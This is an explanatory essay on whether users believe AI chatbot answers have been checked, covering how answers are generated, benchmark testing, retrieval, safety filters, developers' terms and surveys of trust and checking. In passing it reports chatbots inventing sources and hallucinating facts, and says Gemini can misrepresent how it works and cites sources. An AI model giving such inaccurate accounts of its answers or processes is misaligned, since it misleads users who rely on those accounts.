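# Whether people think AI answers have been checked, and what happens when they act on unchecked ones

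## What checking an AI answer goes through before someone reads it

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini is a program that replies in ordinary prose to whatever a person types. It runs on a large language model, a statistical system trained on a very large body of writing to produce text. Search engines now use the same kind of model to write a summary above their list of links, which Google calls an AI Overview. In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) ran the same 12,000 queries on Google in 2024 and 2025, and found that the number of countries receiving AI summaries rose from 7 to 229. By 2025, a summary appeared for 58 per cent of health queries. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reports that more than 300 million people a week ask the chatbot health questions (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*).

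The usual limit for paracetamol in a healthy adult is four grams a day. A chatbot asked for the limit will reply within seconds and will very probably be right, since thousands of leaflets and web pages carry the figure. A *prior check* is any step that tests whether a particular answer is true before the user sees it. *Verification* is what the user, or someone on the user's behalf, does afterwards to find out. Most of what happens between the question and the reply appearing on the screen does not test whether the reply is true.

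### Generating the text

The model builds its reply a fragment at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next fragment from the question and the words so far, and the program picks one and repeats. The probabilities come from pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across huge amounts of text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that this text has no labels marking statements as true or false. The model gets only examples of fluent language. It produces "four grams" because such words tend to follow such a question, and no step in the computation compares the figure with a pharmacology reference.

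Learning from text works well for regular patterns and badly for isolated facts. Spelling follows consistent rules, so spelling errors disappear as models grow, but a model can't infer a particular pet's birthday from any amount of text about other pets. OpenAI's researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the PhD dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, one of the researchers, and got three different titles, all wrong. A model is probably more reliable on the adult limit for paracetamol than on the safe dose of an uncommon drug for a child with poor kidneys, but the two answers would look much alike on the screen.

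A *hallucination* is output that reads as fact but is invented, such as a source or event that does not exist. OpenAI uses the word more broadly, for any plausible but false statement from a model. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and later steps can correct mistakes in earlier ones. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 still hallucinated when it reasoned this way, but significantly less.

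After pretraining, people score or compare sample answers, and developers train the model further towards the kind they preferred. For health answers, some of these raters are doctors. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that physicians have reviewed more than 700,000 example responses to date, and that researchers turn their feedback into criteria for scoring new models. It also reports billions of health messages a week. Even at one billion, all the physicians' reviews so far would amount to fewer than one for every thousand messages in a single week. The physicians reviewed examples and did not check replies before users saw them. Google (2026) likewise tells Gemini users that human reviewers read some of the data it collects, for purposes such as maintaining and improving its services. Doctors' reviews of ChatGPT's health answers therefore don't mean that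 a doctor has checked the dose a particular user is reading.

### Testing a system and checking an answer

Before release, developers test a model on sets of questions and publish the scores. OpenAI's main health test is HealthBench. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a literature survey, describes it as 5,000 health conversations with physician-written scoring guides, developed with the help of 262 physicians across 60 countries. The survey also reports that although average scores were good, worst-case performance was a third lower and behaviour in emergencies remained unreliable.

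Suppose a model gives the right dose for 990 out of 1,000 test questions. A user with a similar question then has roughly a 99 per cent chance of a right answer, which is well worth knowing, but nobody has checked the answer that user receives. The result of a prior check depends on the answer itself. If the reply had read "fourteen grams", a prior check could have stopped it, while the test score would have stayed at 99 per cent because the developer obtained it weeks before the user asked. Fierce Healthcare reports that Ashley Alexander, OpenAI's vice-president of health products, told reporters the latest GPT-5 models recommend emergency care more than 99 per cent of the time when they should. That figure also describes the models rather than any one answer, and users who should have been told to seek emergency care but weren't can't tell from the screen that the model made a mistake.

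OpenAI argues that league tables that count only right answers push developers towards models that guess. On a test of short factual questions, its o4-mini model answered 24 per cent correctly and 75 per cent wrongly, and almost never declined to answer. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 per cent right and 26 per cent wrong, and declined the rest, yet such a table would rank it below o4-mini. These figures come from small models, so they are weak evidence of how often a current model gets a dose wrong. The trade-off between answering and abstaining persists in newer systems. Anthropic, which makes Claude, reports that its Mythos 5.1 model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without access to sources, and so gives both more correct and more incorrect answers.

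OpenAI runs automated monitors on individual replies in live health conversations to track possible factual errors. It found that the share of replies with at least one flag fell by 71 per cent in two months. OpenAI presents the monitors as a way to measure its models, and does not say that flagged replies are held back or that users see the flags.

Nobody checks a calculator's individual sums either, but testing the machine is enough because it applies one fixed procedure to every input. Evidence that the procedure is sound therefore covers sums that no tester tried. A language model has no such procedure for answering questions about doses. Its reply can change with the wording of the question or from one attempt to the next, so a thousand correct answers show only how likely the next one is to be correct.

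A pharmacist's examinations and licence are evidence of average competence, much as a benchmark is, but the pharmacist also sees the individual customer, can ask about liver disease or other medicines, and is professionally accountable for the advice. At a well-run newspaper, at least, an editor reads each article before it is published, and the publisher prints corrections. Editors miss many errors and few papers check every fact, but someone had a chance to catch an error in that particular article.

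### Retrieval, filters and second passes

*Retrieval* means searching the web or a document store and giving the results to the model before it answers. OpenAI's *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, a help page, lists search as one of the tools that can improve accuracy. Retrieval should help with questions about doses, since a model given the text of a leaflet has less to reconstruct from training. S. Shyam Sundar, a researcher on media effects, says in Penn State's *In ChatGPT we trust?* that search engines can offset hallucination by supplying "verified information with references or links". "Verified" overstates it, because search engines rank pages without checking their claims. Aral and colleagues found that AI search cited more low-credibility sources than traditional search did.

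Even a good page does not guarantee a good answer, because the model may depart from it. Aral and colleagues describe a Google summary stating that women who had an abortion ran a higher risk of infection and haemorrhage. The study it referred to was real but had found those risks in women who opted out of abortion. They also cite a 2025 audit in which about 30 per cent of the individual claims made by even a top system were not supported by the sources. Retrieval makes a correct answer more likely, but each answer remains unchecked unless a further step compares it with the page.

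The links under an answer usually come from retrieval. They are a *factuality indicator*, a sign shown with an answer to help the reader judge whether it is true. They make the answer easier to verify for anyone who opens them, and readers tend to trust an answer more when it has them, but they do not show that a person or program compared the answer with the linked page. Google has also offered a button under Gemini's replies that, according to the *Gemini Apps FAQ*, searches for content likely to be similar to or different from what Gemini wrote. The search runs only after the reply has appeared, and only if the user presses the button. Asking the chatbot whether it checked its answer is no substitute for checking, since Gemini can misrepresent how it works, including how it cites sources, according to Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps*.

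Safety filters look for harmful content and don't check whether an answer is true, though people can easily assume they do. OpenAI offers developers a moderation model that scores text in 13 categories, covering harassment, hate, illicit acts, self-harm, sexual content and violence. None of the categories covers false statements. A calm paragraph that recommends a dangerous fourteen grams of paracetamol for a headache might well pass. An accurate, careful reply about overdose could still raise the self-harm score, and OpenAI cautions that even a refusal can trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content.

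The closest thing to a general check before someone reads an AI answer is an automated second pass. gauravanand's *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (2026), a post on Microsoft's Copilot blog, describes one called Critique, for an assistant that writes long research reports. One model drafts the report. A second model checks whether the sources are reputable, the report covers the request, and each key claim cites a reliable source, then produces an improved version. On a benchmark of 100 research tasks, graded by another language model, Critique raised the score for factual accuracy by 2.58 points, slightly less than it raised the scores for breadth and presentation.

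This counts as a prior check, since a false claim with nothing behind it can fail the review. The check is limited because the reviewer tests whether sources support a claim, and the sources may be wrong. The reviewer is also a language model with the same kinds of weakness as the drafter. Few people get this check, because Microsoft restricts Critique to Copilot licence holders who have joined an early-access programme. Other companies can add similar steps to products they build on a model. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* advises them to let Claude say "I don't know", to ground its responses in direct quotations and to verify claims with citations. Each app's builder decides whether to do any of this, and users generally can't tell.

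### Answers that do get a prior check

In a few settings the check is stronger, though it usually doesn't cover the whole answer. For example, a health service can build a chatbot that returns only passages its clinicians have approved. The clinicians will have checked the sentence about four grams before anyone asks, but not whether it suits a particular user, who may be asking about a child. If the chatbot paraphrases the passage, the user reads wording the clinicians haven't approved.

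The clearest example of a checked AI answer is a mathematical proof that has passed a proof checker such as Lean. A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, so it tests that particular proof from start to finish. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the original question.

ChatGPT can write and run a short program to do arithmetic, but running the program doesn't check the numbers the model puts into it. For a 20-kilogram child and a limit of 15 milligrams per kilogram, the program will return a single dose of 300 milligrams. If the model uses 25 instead of 15, the program will return 500 milligrams, which is too high even though the multiplication is correct.

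Human review is harder to classify. Suppose a hospital has a pharmacist read every message that a model drafts before it goes to a patient. This review is a prior check for the patient, but it is verification for the pharmacist, who may have received a draft that had not been checked. A dose question in an ordinary consumer chat normally gets none of these checks.

### What the developers tell users

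The companies' own terms leave checking to the user. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), users accept that output may not always be accurate and that they "must evaluate Output for accuracy and appropriateness" before using or sharing it. OpenAI's *Business Terms* likewise make the customer solely responsible for evaluating accuracy. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) tell users not to rely on outputs "without independently confirming their accuracy", and warn that an inaccurate output may look accurate because it is detailed. A dose in milligrams, for example, looks precise whether or not it is right. Anthropic's help page *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses* asks users to scrutinise any high-stakes advice, and Google tells users not to rely on Gemini for medical, legal or financial advice. Microsoft's terms went furthest, describing Copilot as "for entertainment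 purposes only". Windows Central reported that a spokesperson called this legacy language after it drew ridicule.

Lawyers write such terms to limit liability, so the terms are poor evidence of a product's accuracy. They are somewhat better evidence of whether answers are checked, because a company that checked every answer would have good commercial reasons to say so. Executives say the same outside the contracts. According to the Free Press Journal, Nick Turley of OpenAI told an interviewer that the company would keep advising users to double-check answers until ChatGPT is provably more reliable than human experts in every domain.

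OpenAI's product announcement *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) has a section headed "Built with physicians" and promises "support that people can trust". It also states that the product is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. These statements are compatible, since the physicians helped to shape and test the system. A reader in a hurry could easily take the heading to mean that physicians vouch for each answer.

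### Trust, reliance and the argument in four premises

A person's *belief about checking* is what they think has been done to make sure an answer is true. This differs from how accurate they think the answer is. For example, most people expect a calculator to be right without thinking that anyone checked the sum.

*Trust* is an attitude, the expectation that the answer is right or that the system has good intentions and performs well. *Reliance* is a behaviour, acting on the answer or adopting it as one's own, such as taking painkillers up to the limit a chatbot gives. Someone with a bad headache and no leaflet may rely on a figure they half doubt, while someone else may trust the figure and take nothing. *Overreliance* is relying on a wrong answer, such as taking fourteen grams because the chatbot gave that as the limit. *Underreliance* is rejecting a right answer, such as refusing a safe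 dose and going without relief. *Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation instead of looking for evidence oneself, such as not reading the leaflet in the packet because the chatbot has already given a number.

With these terms, the argument about unchecked answers comes down to four premises:

1. Many users think that someone or something has checked the answers they read.
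2. That belief makes them rely on the answers more.
3. Answers are still wrong often enough to matter.
4. In some sectors nothing catches the error before it does harm.

If all four premises are true, the mistaken belief that answers have been checked causes harm, and correcting it would prevent some of that harm. But any of the premises could be false on its own. The second would be false if people rely on chatbots because they are quick or because earlier answers turned out well, and telling users that nobody checked the answers would then change little. The third could be false for common medicines but true for tax rules or case law. The fourth depends less on the model than on people such as pharmacists, editors and court clerks, and is likely to vary most between fields.

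## What people believe about how answers are produced and checked

Polls test only indirectly the premise that many users think someone or something has checked the answers they read. Pollsters ask how a chatbot produces an answer, whether its answers are accurate, or whether anyone regulates it. Each is a *proxy question*, a question on a related topic that stands in for one about checking itself.

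Survey questions that ask about checking indirectly can mislead. Suppose someone reads in a chatbot's reply that the daily limit for paracetamol is four grams. They may think the chatbot copied the figure from a medical database, without wondering who checked the database. They may be sure the figure is right only because earlier answers turned out well. Or they may believe that the government regulates chatbots, but only in how companies handle personal data, not in what the chatbots say about doses. A pollster could mistake any of these for a belief that the answer was checked, when the person may have no belief about checking at all.

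### Where people think the answer comes from

The Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, asked Americans what happens when you ask a tool like ChatGPT a question. Forty-five per cent thought the tool looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21 per cent thought it follows a script of prewritten responses. An ordinary chatbot instead composes its reply from patterns it learned in training, which at most about a third of those polled can have known.

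These two mistakes could lead people to think an answer has been checked, because both assume that the answer existed before anyone asked the question. Someone wrote the database entry or scripted line, and the writer or an editor had a chance to check it. A chatbot limited to clinician-approved passages does work this way. A person who thinks ChatGPT does too could reasonably conclude that somebody has read the sentence about four grams. Believing in a script supports that conclusion more strongly than believing in a database, since a company that wrote its chatbot's replies in advance would presumably have read them, while a database might contain anything.

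A UK survey seems to show much better understanding. According to DRCF's *Understanding Consumer Use of Generative AI* (2025), 71 per cent of people picked the right definition of generative AI, the family of programs that includes chatbots. DRCF, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, brings together four UK regulators. A research firm surveyed 4,000 people online for it in January 2025, with quotas for age, gender, region and several other characteristics, so the sample should resemble UK internet users fairly well. Respondents chose between these descriptions:

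| Type of artificial intelligence described | Share choosing it |
|---|---|
| Produces text, images or audio in response to prompts or instructions (correct) | 71% |
| Produces text, images or audio randomly | 14% |
| Predicts the future from past events | 9% |
| Operates heavy machinery | 2% |
| None of the above | 4% |

The correct description covers what generative AI produces but not how. A person who thinks ChatGPT looks everything up in a database could still choose it, because a database also returns text in response to a request. The other descriptions were deliberately easy to reject. In an early draft they were closer to the right answer, which confused people who knew more about AI, so the researchers made them more clearly incorrect.

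The two results are therefore compatible, even leaving aside that they come from different countries. If the same people had given both sets of answers, at least 37 per cent of them would have passed DRCF's test while also picturing a database or a script. The Searchlight question is more useful for the premise because it is about where the answer comes from. It may overstate the confusion somewhat, because someone who has watched ChatGPT search the web could choose "database" as the closest option.

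People make modest claims about how well they understand generative AI. In the UK survey, 52 per cent said they could explain it at least partially, and only 10 per cent said they could explain it in detail. Even among people who used it every day, more than half did not feel able to explain it in detail.

Some readers don't know that they are reading AI output. When DRCF's researchers asked people directly, 35 per cent said they had used a generative AI tool. Another 15 per cent said they had not, or weren't sure, but then reported using one of the tools on a list. A further 25 per cent recognised AI summaries from pictures of Google and Bing results. DRCF calls the last two groups, together 40 per cent of the sample, "unconscious users", though it would be more accurate to say that most of them had seen generative AI than that they had used it.

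People who don't know they are reading an AI answer can hardly have a view on how such answers are checked. Presumably they apply to the summary whatever they already believe about Google or the websites it lists. Of those who used the summaries without knowing that AI had produced them, 72 per cent found them helpful, about the same as the 70 per cent among consumers generally. A belief that Google has checked the summary would count as a belief that an AI answer has been checked, but researchers would miss it if they asked only about chatbots.

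### What users say when someone asks them to explain

Interviews show in more detail what people believe, although the samples are far too small to show how common each belief is. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, interviewed 19 ChatGPT users, mainly about privacy, and asked how they thought the system handled what they typed. Eight pictured what the researchers call a "super searcher", which breaks the question into keywords, searches the internet or a database drawn from it, and combines what it finds. Four treated the process as a kind of magic or a black box. Six, all with technical backgrounds, understood that a single trained model generates the reply word by word.

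*Impact of Criterion-Based Reflection on Prospective Physics Teachers' Perceptions of ChatGPT-Generated Content* (2024) reports that trainee physics teachers working with ChatGPT's output also described ChatGPT as a database, although they had no instruction to comment on how it works. This was the most common idea they expressed, and none of them described a language model in any detail. One trainee said "It's just a database". That remark is a reason not to read too much into the Searchlight figure, because people can think of ChatGPT as a database and still have a low opinion of it.

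Several interviewees in *Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems* (2024) described ChatGPT as a data mining or scraping tool that combines huge amounts of internet material, possibly including forums, with some ability to predict text. A person who thinks an answer about paracetamol came partly from a forum has little reason to think a pharmacist approved it. Some users plainly know that looking up information is different from checking it.

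The super-searcher picture has also become less wrong over time. When Zhang and colleagues did their research in 2023, ChatGPT answered mostly from what it had learned in training, but chatbots now often search the web first. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 university students use Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, inside the Edge browser, where it can fetch current information. The students explained its behaviour by combining what they already believed about language models with what they knew of internet search, which is a sensible starting point for this product.

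The students' mistakes were about what happens after the search. Many thought Copilot would give the same response to the same question later if its sources on the topic had not changed. A language model's reply can vary even when the sources stay the same, unlike the output of a system that only passes on what it finds. The students also often blamed themselves when Copilot didn't return what they wanted, thinking a better prompt would have fixed it. Someone who explains failures this way has less reason to wonder whether anything checks the system's output.

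### Links, confidence labels and imagined reviewers

Links are probably the most common reason people think a chatbot's answer has had some checking. CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* reports on interviews with people in the United States and India who used chatbots at least weekly and followed the news. Most of them took cited sources as an assurance of accuracy and rarely clicked through every time. They tended to describe chatbots in human terms, so they often assumed that the chatbot had "read" and "understood" the pages it linked to and that its summary would therefore match them.

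One American told CNTI there was no need to check because "you can always double check if you want to". This treats the possibility of a check as if it were a check. The reasoning makes some sense for a shop that displays its scales in front of customers. Even if few customers weigh anything, the shop is less likely to cheat because a dishonest shopkeeper fears being caught. But the risk of being caught does not prevent errors in a summary written by a language model.

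Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, came closest to recording a belief about checking in a user's own words. They interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a drug's side effects, with signs of high or low confidence. A 23-year-old woman took high confidence to mean "okay, you double-checked, you verified", and said she wouldn't need to check the answer herself. She expressed both the belief described in the first premise and the effect claimed for it in the second.

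Other participants read the same signs differently. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. Several changed their interpretation during the interview. The woman was also reacting to a label in a mock-up. Her remark shows how a confidence label can lead people to believe that answers have been checked, but it is much weaker evidence that they believe this about ordinary replies without a label.

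A 17-year-old in the same study said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research", although he also said that chatbots had given him links to fake websites and to websites that did not exist. This suggests that telling people about invented sources may not be enough to change how they see an answer with links.

Fewer participants in these studies believed in an actual human reviewer. Some of those who held the super-searcher picture expected human intervention or fixed rules to play a part in the reply, and Zhang and colleagues report that one of them assumed there were humans in the loop. Another participant thought that human reviewers might label earlier responses as good or bad and decide whether ChatGPT could use them again. This is a distorted version of the scoring that developers use in training. The difference matters because, if reviewers approved particular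 answers for reuse, the next person to ask about paracetamol might receive one that somebody had checked.

Three participants in the same study mentioned review by OpenAI staff as a privacy concern. People can therefore know that a company's employees read some conversations without feeling reassured that the answers are accurate.

### Whether people think the answers are accurate

Polls about accuracy have larger samples. Deloitte's *Generative AI* (2023) covers a representative sample of 4,150 UK consumers aged 16 to 75. Among the 1,096 who had used a generative AI tool, 43 per cent agreed with the statement "Generative AI always produces factually accurate responses". Agreement was 28 per cent among everyone who had heard of such tools and 55 per cent among the 347 people who had used one for work. A single survey can't show whether using the tools makes people more likely to believe the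 statement or whether people who already believe it are more likely to use the tools.

*Generative AI* (Stanton and Lee, 2024) reported the next year's results for Deloitte. The share who thought generative AI was always accurate had fallen to 36 per cent of users and 25 per cent of those who had heard of the tools. With samples this large, chance would not easily explain the drop among users. But the share of people who had used the tools rose from 26 to 36 per cent over the same period, so the number of users who held this belief probably grew. Multiplying the figures puts them at about 11 per cent of all UK consumers in 2023 and about 13 per cent in 2024.

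In May 2026 Deloitte polled 4,156 people and found that 63 per cent had now used a generative AI application. A quarter of users had asked for health advice, and 38 per cent of these believed that generative AI always produces factually accurate information. Among those who had asked about personal problems, the figure was 42 per cent. These results can't extend the earlier series, because they cover only people who chose to ask such questions and presumably trusted the tools more to begin with. Still, on Deloitte's figures, roughly 6 per cent of people in the UK aged 16 to 75, or about three million, have asked AI for health advice and think that it is always accurate.

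The true share of people who think that chatbots never make factual errors is probably well below 43 per cent. Taken literally, "always accurate" is refuted by one known mistake. Warren and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly, in May 2025, and 81 per cent said that a chatbot had given them false or inaccurate information in the previous 30 days. The average response to "I assume that AI responses are accurate unless proven otherwise" was 3.10 on a five-point scale, almost exactly in the middle. The countries and questions differ, but it seems likely that many of the people who agreed with Deloitte's statement meant something like "usually accurate". Survey respondents also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given.

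Even if a person sincerely answered "always", we would not know why they thought so. They might suppose that doctors read the health answers, or they might trust a chatbot as they trust a calculator, without supposing that anyone checks it. The Deloitte series is therefore good evidence that a large minority of users see little need to check an answer, but it does not reliably show that they think somebody already has.

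### The polls that show distrust

Other surveys, by contrast, found that many people doubt chatbots' answers. KFF, a US health-policy research organisation, found in 2024 that 36 per cent of AI users trusted chatbots at least a fair amount on health and 24 per cent on politics, compared with 66 per cent on practical tasks. In the same poll, 56 per cent of the public and half of AI users were not confident that they could tell true from false in a chatbot's responses. Pew Research Center found that many of the small group of Americans who get news from chatbots were unsure what was true, and about half said they at least sometimes saw news there that they thought was inaccurate.

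In the UK, DRCF found moderate trust overall, with 32 per cent of people saying that outputs could be mostly or completely trusted in personal life and 28 per cent saying so for professional life. The most common concern was the potential for misinformation, which 38 per cent selected. Yet when asked about benefits, people most often chose generative AI's ability to process lots of information "quickly and accurately", which 40 per cent selected.

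These results make it very unlikely that most of the public believes every answer is reliably checked. If people thought that a competent person had read each health answer before release, surely more than 36 per cent of users would trust the answers a fair amount. But the premise is only about "many users", and a large minority would satisfy it. A third of the UK public mostly or completely trusts the outputs, so a large minority could still believe that answers are checked.

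People can also distrust AI in general and still accept particular answers. Well over half of CNTI's interviewees said that a chatbot had given them inaccurate information at least once, though few could describe an instance, and this had not discouraged them from using chatbots. They were more forgiving of chatbots than of the news media, and when a chatbot got something wrong, they gently corrected it and continued.

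The finding about telling true from false concerns people's confidence in their own judgement. People who lack that confidence can still believe that AI answers have been checked, and if they do, the belief might even matter more. A person who can't tell whether four grams is a safe limit has more reason than a pharmacist to rely on a check they imagine has taken place.

### Whether people think anyone regulates it

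Believing that AI tools are regulated is a little closer to believing that their answers are checked, because regulation involves an outside party with a duty to protect the user. DRCF found that only 29 per cent of the UK sample were confident that generative AI tools are well regulated, while 38 per cent were not and the rest had no view or didn't know. When asked which of a list of public bodies were responsible, 32 per cent said there was no regulation. The body chosen most often, by 25 per cent, was the National Cyber Security Centre, which gives advice on computer security and is not a regulator.

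The exception is the group that trusts AI most. DRCF sorted its respondents into five groups by attitude and called the most enthusiastic, 18 per cent of the sample, "Confident Embracers". In this group, 86 per cent thought that outputs could be mostly or completely trusted in personal life, and 76 per cent were confident that the tools are well regulated, including 32 per cent who were completely confident. DRCF writes that they "assume that regulation is in place to protect them". The Confident Embracers who were confident in regulation make up about 14 per cent of the whole sample, and nearly half of all respondents who were confident in it.

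This finding supports the argument less than it appears to, even though the people who rely most on AI also think that someone is looking after them. First, the researchers grouped people with similar attitudes, so the overlap between high trust and high confidence in regulation is partly a product of the sorting. Second, DRCF reports that these same people know the technology makes errors and believe they have ways to deal with them. They seem to think of regulation as a general safety net, because if they believed it removed errors from individual answers, they would need no strategies of their own.

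The work of the four UK regulators has little to do with whether a chatbot's answer is true. Ofcom oversees online services and broadcasting, the Information Commissioner's Office protects personal data, the Competition and Markets Authority covers competition and consumer protection, and the Financial Conduct Authority supervises financial firms. None of this involves reading a chatbot's replies before users do. It is hard to tell from a question about regulation how many chatbot users mistakenly think regulators check individual answers.

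American views are similarly divided. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* reports that 44 per cent of adults had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI effectively, and 47 per cent had little or none. The question is about the government's competence, so people could trust it to regulate AI well without believing that it already does. The Annenberg Public Policy Center describes a bipartisan demand for AI regulation. People who want new rules presumably don't rely on existing ones to catch errors in AI answers, such as a wrong dose.

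### How much the proxy questions can support

None of these polls asked people whether anyone had checked the answer in front of them. The UK regulators' survey came closest by asking about regulation, but that is still a different question. The claim that people think AI answers have been checked therefore rests on inference from related questions and on remarks by a few interviewees.

The evidence best supports a weaker claim, that many people hold beliefs which make checking seem either already done or unnecessary. Two-thirds of the Americans in the Searchlight poll thought that the answer existed before the question, and over a third of UK users in Deloitte's 2023 and 2024 surveys said that answers are always accurate. Probably far fewer people believe that someone actually checks the answers. The 21 per cent of Searchlight respondents who pictured prewritten responses might be a reasonable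 first estimate, since a script needs a human author, but the true figure could easily be higher or lower. Some of the 45 per cent who chose the database may imagine expert editors behind it, and some of the 21 per cent may have been thinking of the menus on a bank's website, without any view of who checks the text.

A pollster could easily show people an answer and ask whether, before it appeared, a person had read it, a program had compared it with a source, or nobody had done anything to it. The question would also need an option for people who had never considered the matter, which might be the most popular choice. In the UK survey, a third of respondents had no opinion on whether AI is well regulated. When one ChatGPT user interviewed by Zhang and colleagues tried to explain how the system produced its replies, they called it a black box and said "I never thought about that before".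 Someone like this may accept a chatbot's paracetamol dose as readily as someone who thinks a pharmacist checked it, but they have no mistaken belief for a warning to correct.

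## How often people check answers, and what they count as checking

Doubts about chatbots don't reliably lead people to check the answers. F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey of 1,500 adults in the United States and the UK. Among chatbot users, 80.9 per cent said they had felt uncertain at some point while using one, and 35.5 per cent said they rarely or never checked the answers. If the same users answered both questions, at least 16 per cent of them had felt uncertain and still rarely or never checked. F-Secure sells security software and gains when people worry about AI, so its figures need independent confirmation.

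The DRCF, a group of UK regulators, asked people who had used generative AI whether they had ever tried any of a list of ways to check its output. In the group most hostile to AI, which it calls "Sceptical Rejectors", 43 per cent had tried none of them, compared with 13 per cent of the enthusiastic "Confident Embracers". The most distrustful users were the least likely to have checked. But they also use AI less, and not checking is a problem only for people who rely on the answer, since those who don't intend to act on it have little reason to look it up.

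Pyae (2026), in *Verification Without Distrust*, surveyed 153 frequent chatbot users, mostly students, and found almost no correlation (0.01) between trusting a chatbot's answers and claiming to double-check them. When Pyae excluded five people who gave the same response to every question, the correlation was -0.12, so users who trust chatbots more may check slightly less.

Knowing about hallucinations doesn't always change how much people trust chatbots. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, questioned 187 users, most of them in Germany and Switzerland. Of these, 82 per cent knew that chatbots invent things and 68 per cent had seen it happen, yet 49 per cent reported no change in their trust. Some trusted answers less when mistakes mattered more. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but reported 70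 to 80 per cent trust when the answer had to be correct.

### What people say they do

In the survey of 1,000 American users by Warren and colleagues, 39 people said they never verified a chatbot's answers, 14 said they always did, and the other 947 said they sometimes did. The question defined verification loosely, covering seven steps that included talking to a friend and asking the chatbot how confident it was. Someone who once mentioned an answer to a friend is therefore presumably counted as a checker, as is someone who routinely looks up medication doses.

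The same people rated their agreement with five statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement | Average |
|---|---|
| I often double-check AI responses for accuracy | 3.41 |
| I don't fact-check AI responses unless the information seems obviously false | 3.12 |
| I assume that AI responses are accurate unless proven otherwise | 3.10 |
| Fact-checking AI responses takes too much time | 2.92 |
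| I'm uncertain about how to verify the accuracy of AI responses | 2.70 |

On average, people leaned slightly towards saying both that they often double-check answers and that they check only what seems obviously false. Responses varied widely, and many people agreed with each statement while many others disagreed. Checking only what seems obviously false would miss the errors that are hardest to spot. For example, a reader might well question a daily paracetamol limit of fourteen grams but not one of six grams, which looks ordinary but is also too much.

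Reading an answer carefully is a poor way to find such errors. In a separate experiment, Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American adults a chatbot's answer about plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. Some saw a correct answer and others an incorrect one. The incorrect drug answer gave a starting dose five times too high. After at least 30 seconds with the answer, people rated correct answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and incorrect answers 3.63.

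DRCF's figures suggest less checking than the American survey does. Only 24 per cent of UK users had ever checked an output with an ordinary web search, 14 per cent had reviewed the AI's references, and 21 per cent had done none of the listed checks. Part of the gap is probably because Warren and colleagues excluded anyone who used AI less than monthly and DRCF did not. Among daily users in DRCF's sample, only 9 per cent had done none of the checks. DRCF notes that its data don't show how regularly people check.

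F-Secure asked how regularly people check, and found that 30 per cent of users check regularly, 35 per cent only sometimes and 36 per cent rarely or never. In its summary, F-Secure applies the last figure to answers "that sound confident", but its chart describes checking in general. People who used chatbots for many kinds of task were more likely to check rarely or never (41 per cent) than people who kept them to certain tasks (26 per cent). F-Secure also claims that people check no more carefully when the subject is sensitive, but it gives no breakdown by subject. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, 39 per cent said that high stakes prompted them to double-check.

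When F-Secure asked what stopped people from checking, the most common reasons were having no reliable source to check against (38 per cent) and thinking the answer looked good enough (34 per cent). Fewer people cited a lack of time (19 per cent) or not knowing how to check (15 per cent). The published reasons do not include believing that someone had already checked the answer. Surveys showing that people don't check answers are therefore not enough on their own to show that people think someone else has checked them.

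### Checking at work

Many employees don't check AI output, even though a mistake can lose them a client or a job. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by the consulting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66 per cent of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. More than half reported mistakes at work because they had relied on AI too much. They also cite an index from EY, another consulting firm, in which fewer than a third of users regularly verified what AI produced.

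Two-thirds of employees rely on unverified output, and 95 per cent of American users verify at least some of the time. Both can be true, because an employee who looks up the figures in a client report but accepts the summary of a meeting belongs in both groups. The 66 per cent figure doesn't separate employees who never check from those who occasionally skip a check, so it is weak evidence of how much unchecked material gets into people's work. The reported mistakes are more worrying, because they suggest that in many workplaces at least some of that material was wrong and had consequences.

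A colleague or manager may catch an error that the first employee missed, but they may also assume that the sender has already checked the answer. In F-Secure's survey, 21 per cent of users had shared an AI answer before verifying it. Someone who receives such an answer in a colleague's email has more reason to think that somebody checked it than the person who got it from the chatbot, but that belief may be just as wrong.

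### What people do when researchers can see it

Browsing records show far less checking than the surveys do. According to *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026), people clicked on a cited source in 1 per cent of visits to search pages with an AI Overview. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 per cent of those visits, compared with 15 per cent of visits to pages without an Overview. Pew Research Center analysed browsing data from 900 American adults in March 2025 and also found that people very rarely clicked on the cited sources. The two analyses may share data.

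The 1 per cent figure is probably only a rough estimate of how often people check AI Overviews. The researchers counted clicks on only the first three cited links, and browsing data can't show whether someone checked another way, such as by phoning a pharmacist. Some people who clicked presumably just wanted to read more. Many searches, such as one for a film's running time, hardly need a check.

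The 1 per cent figure is compatible with DRCF's finding that 14 per cent of users had reviewed an AI's references, because the survey counts people who have ever checked, while the browsing data count visits. Someone who reads a hundred summaries and opens one source has a click rate of 1 per cent, and can truthfully tell a pollster they have looked at references. The browsing data are more useful for the argument about unchecked answers, because harm comes from individual answers.

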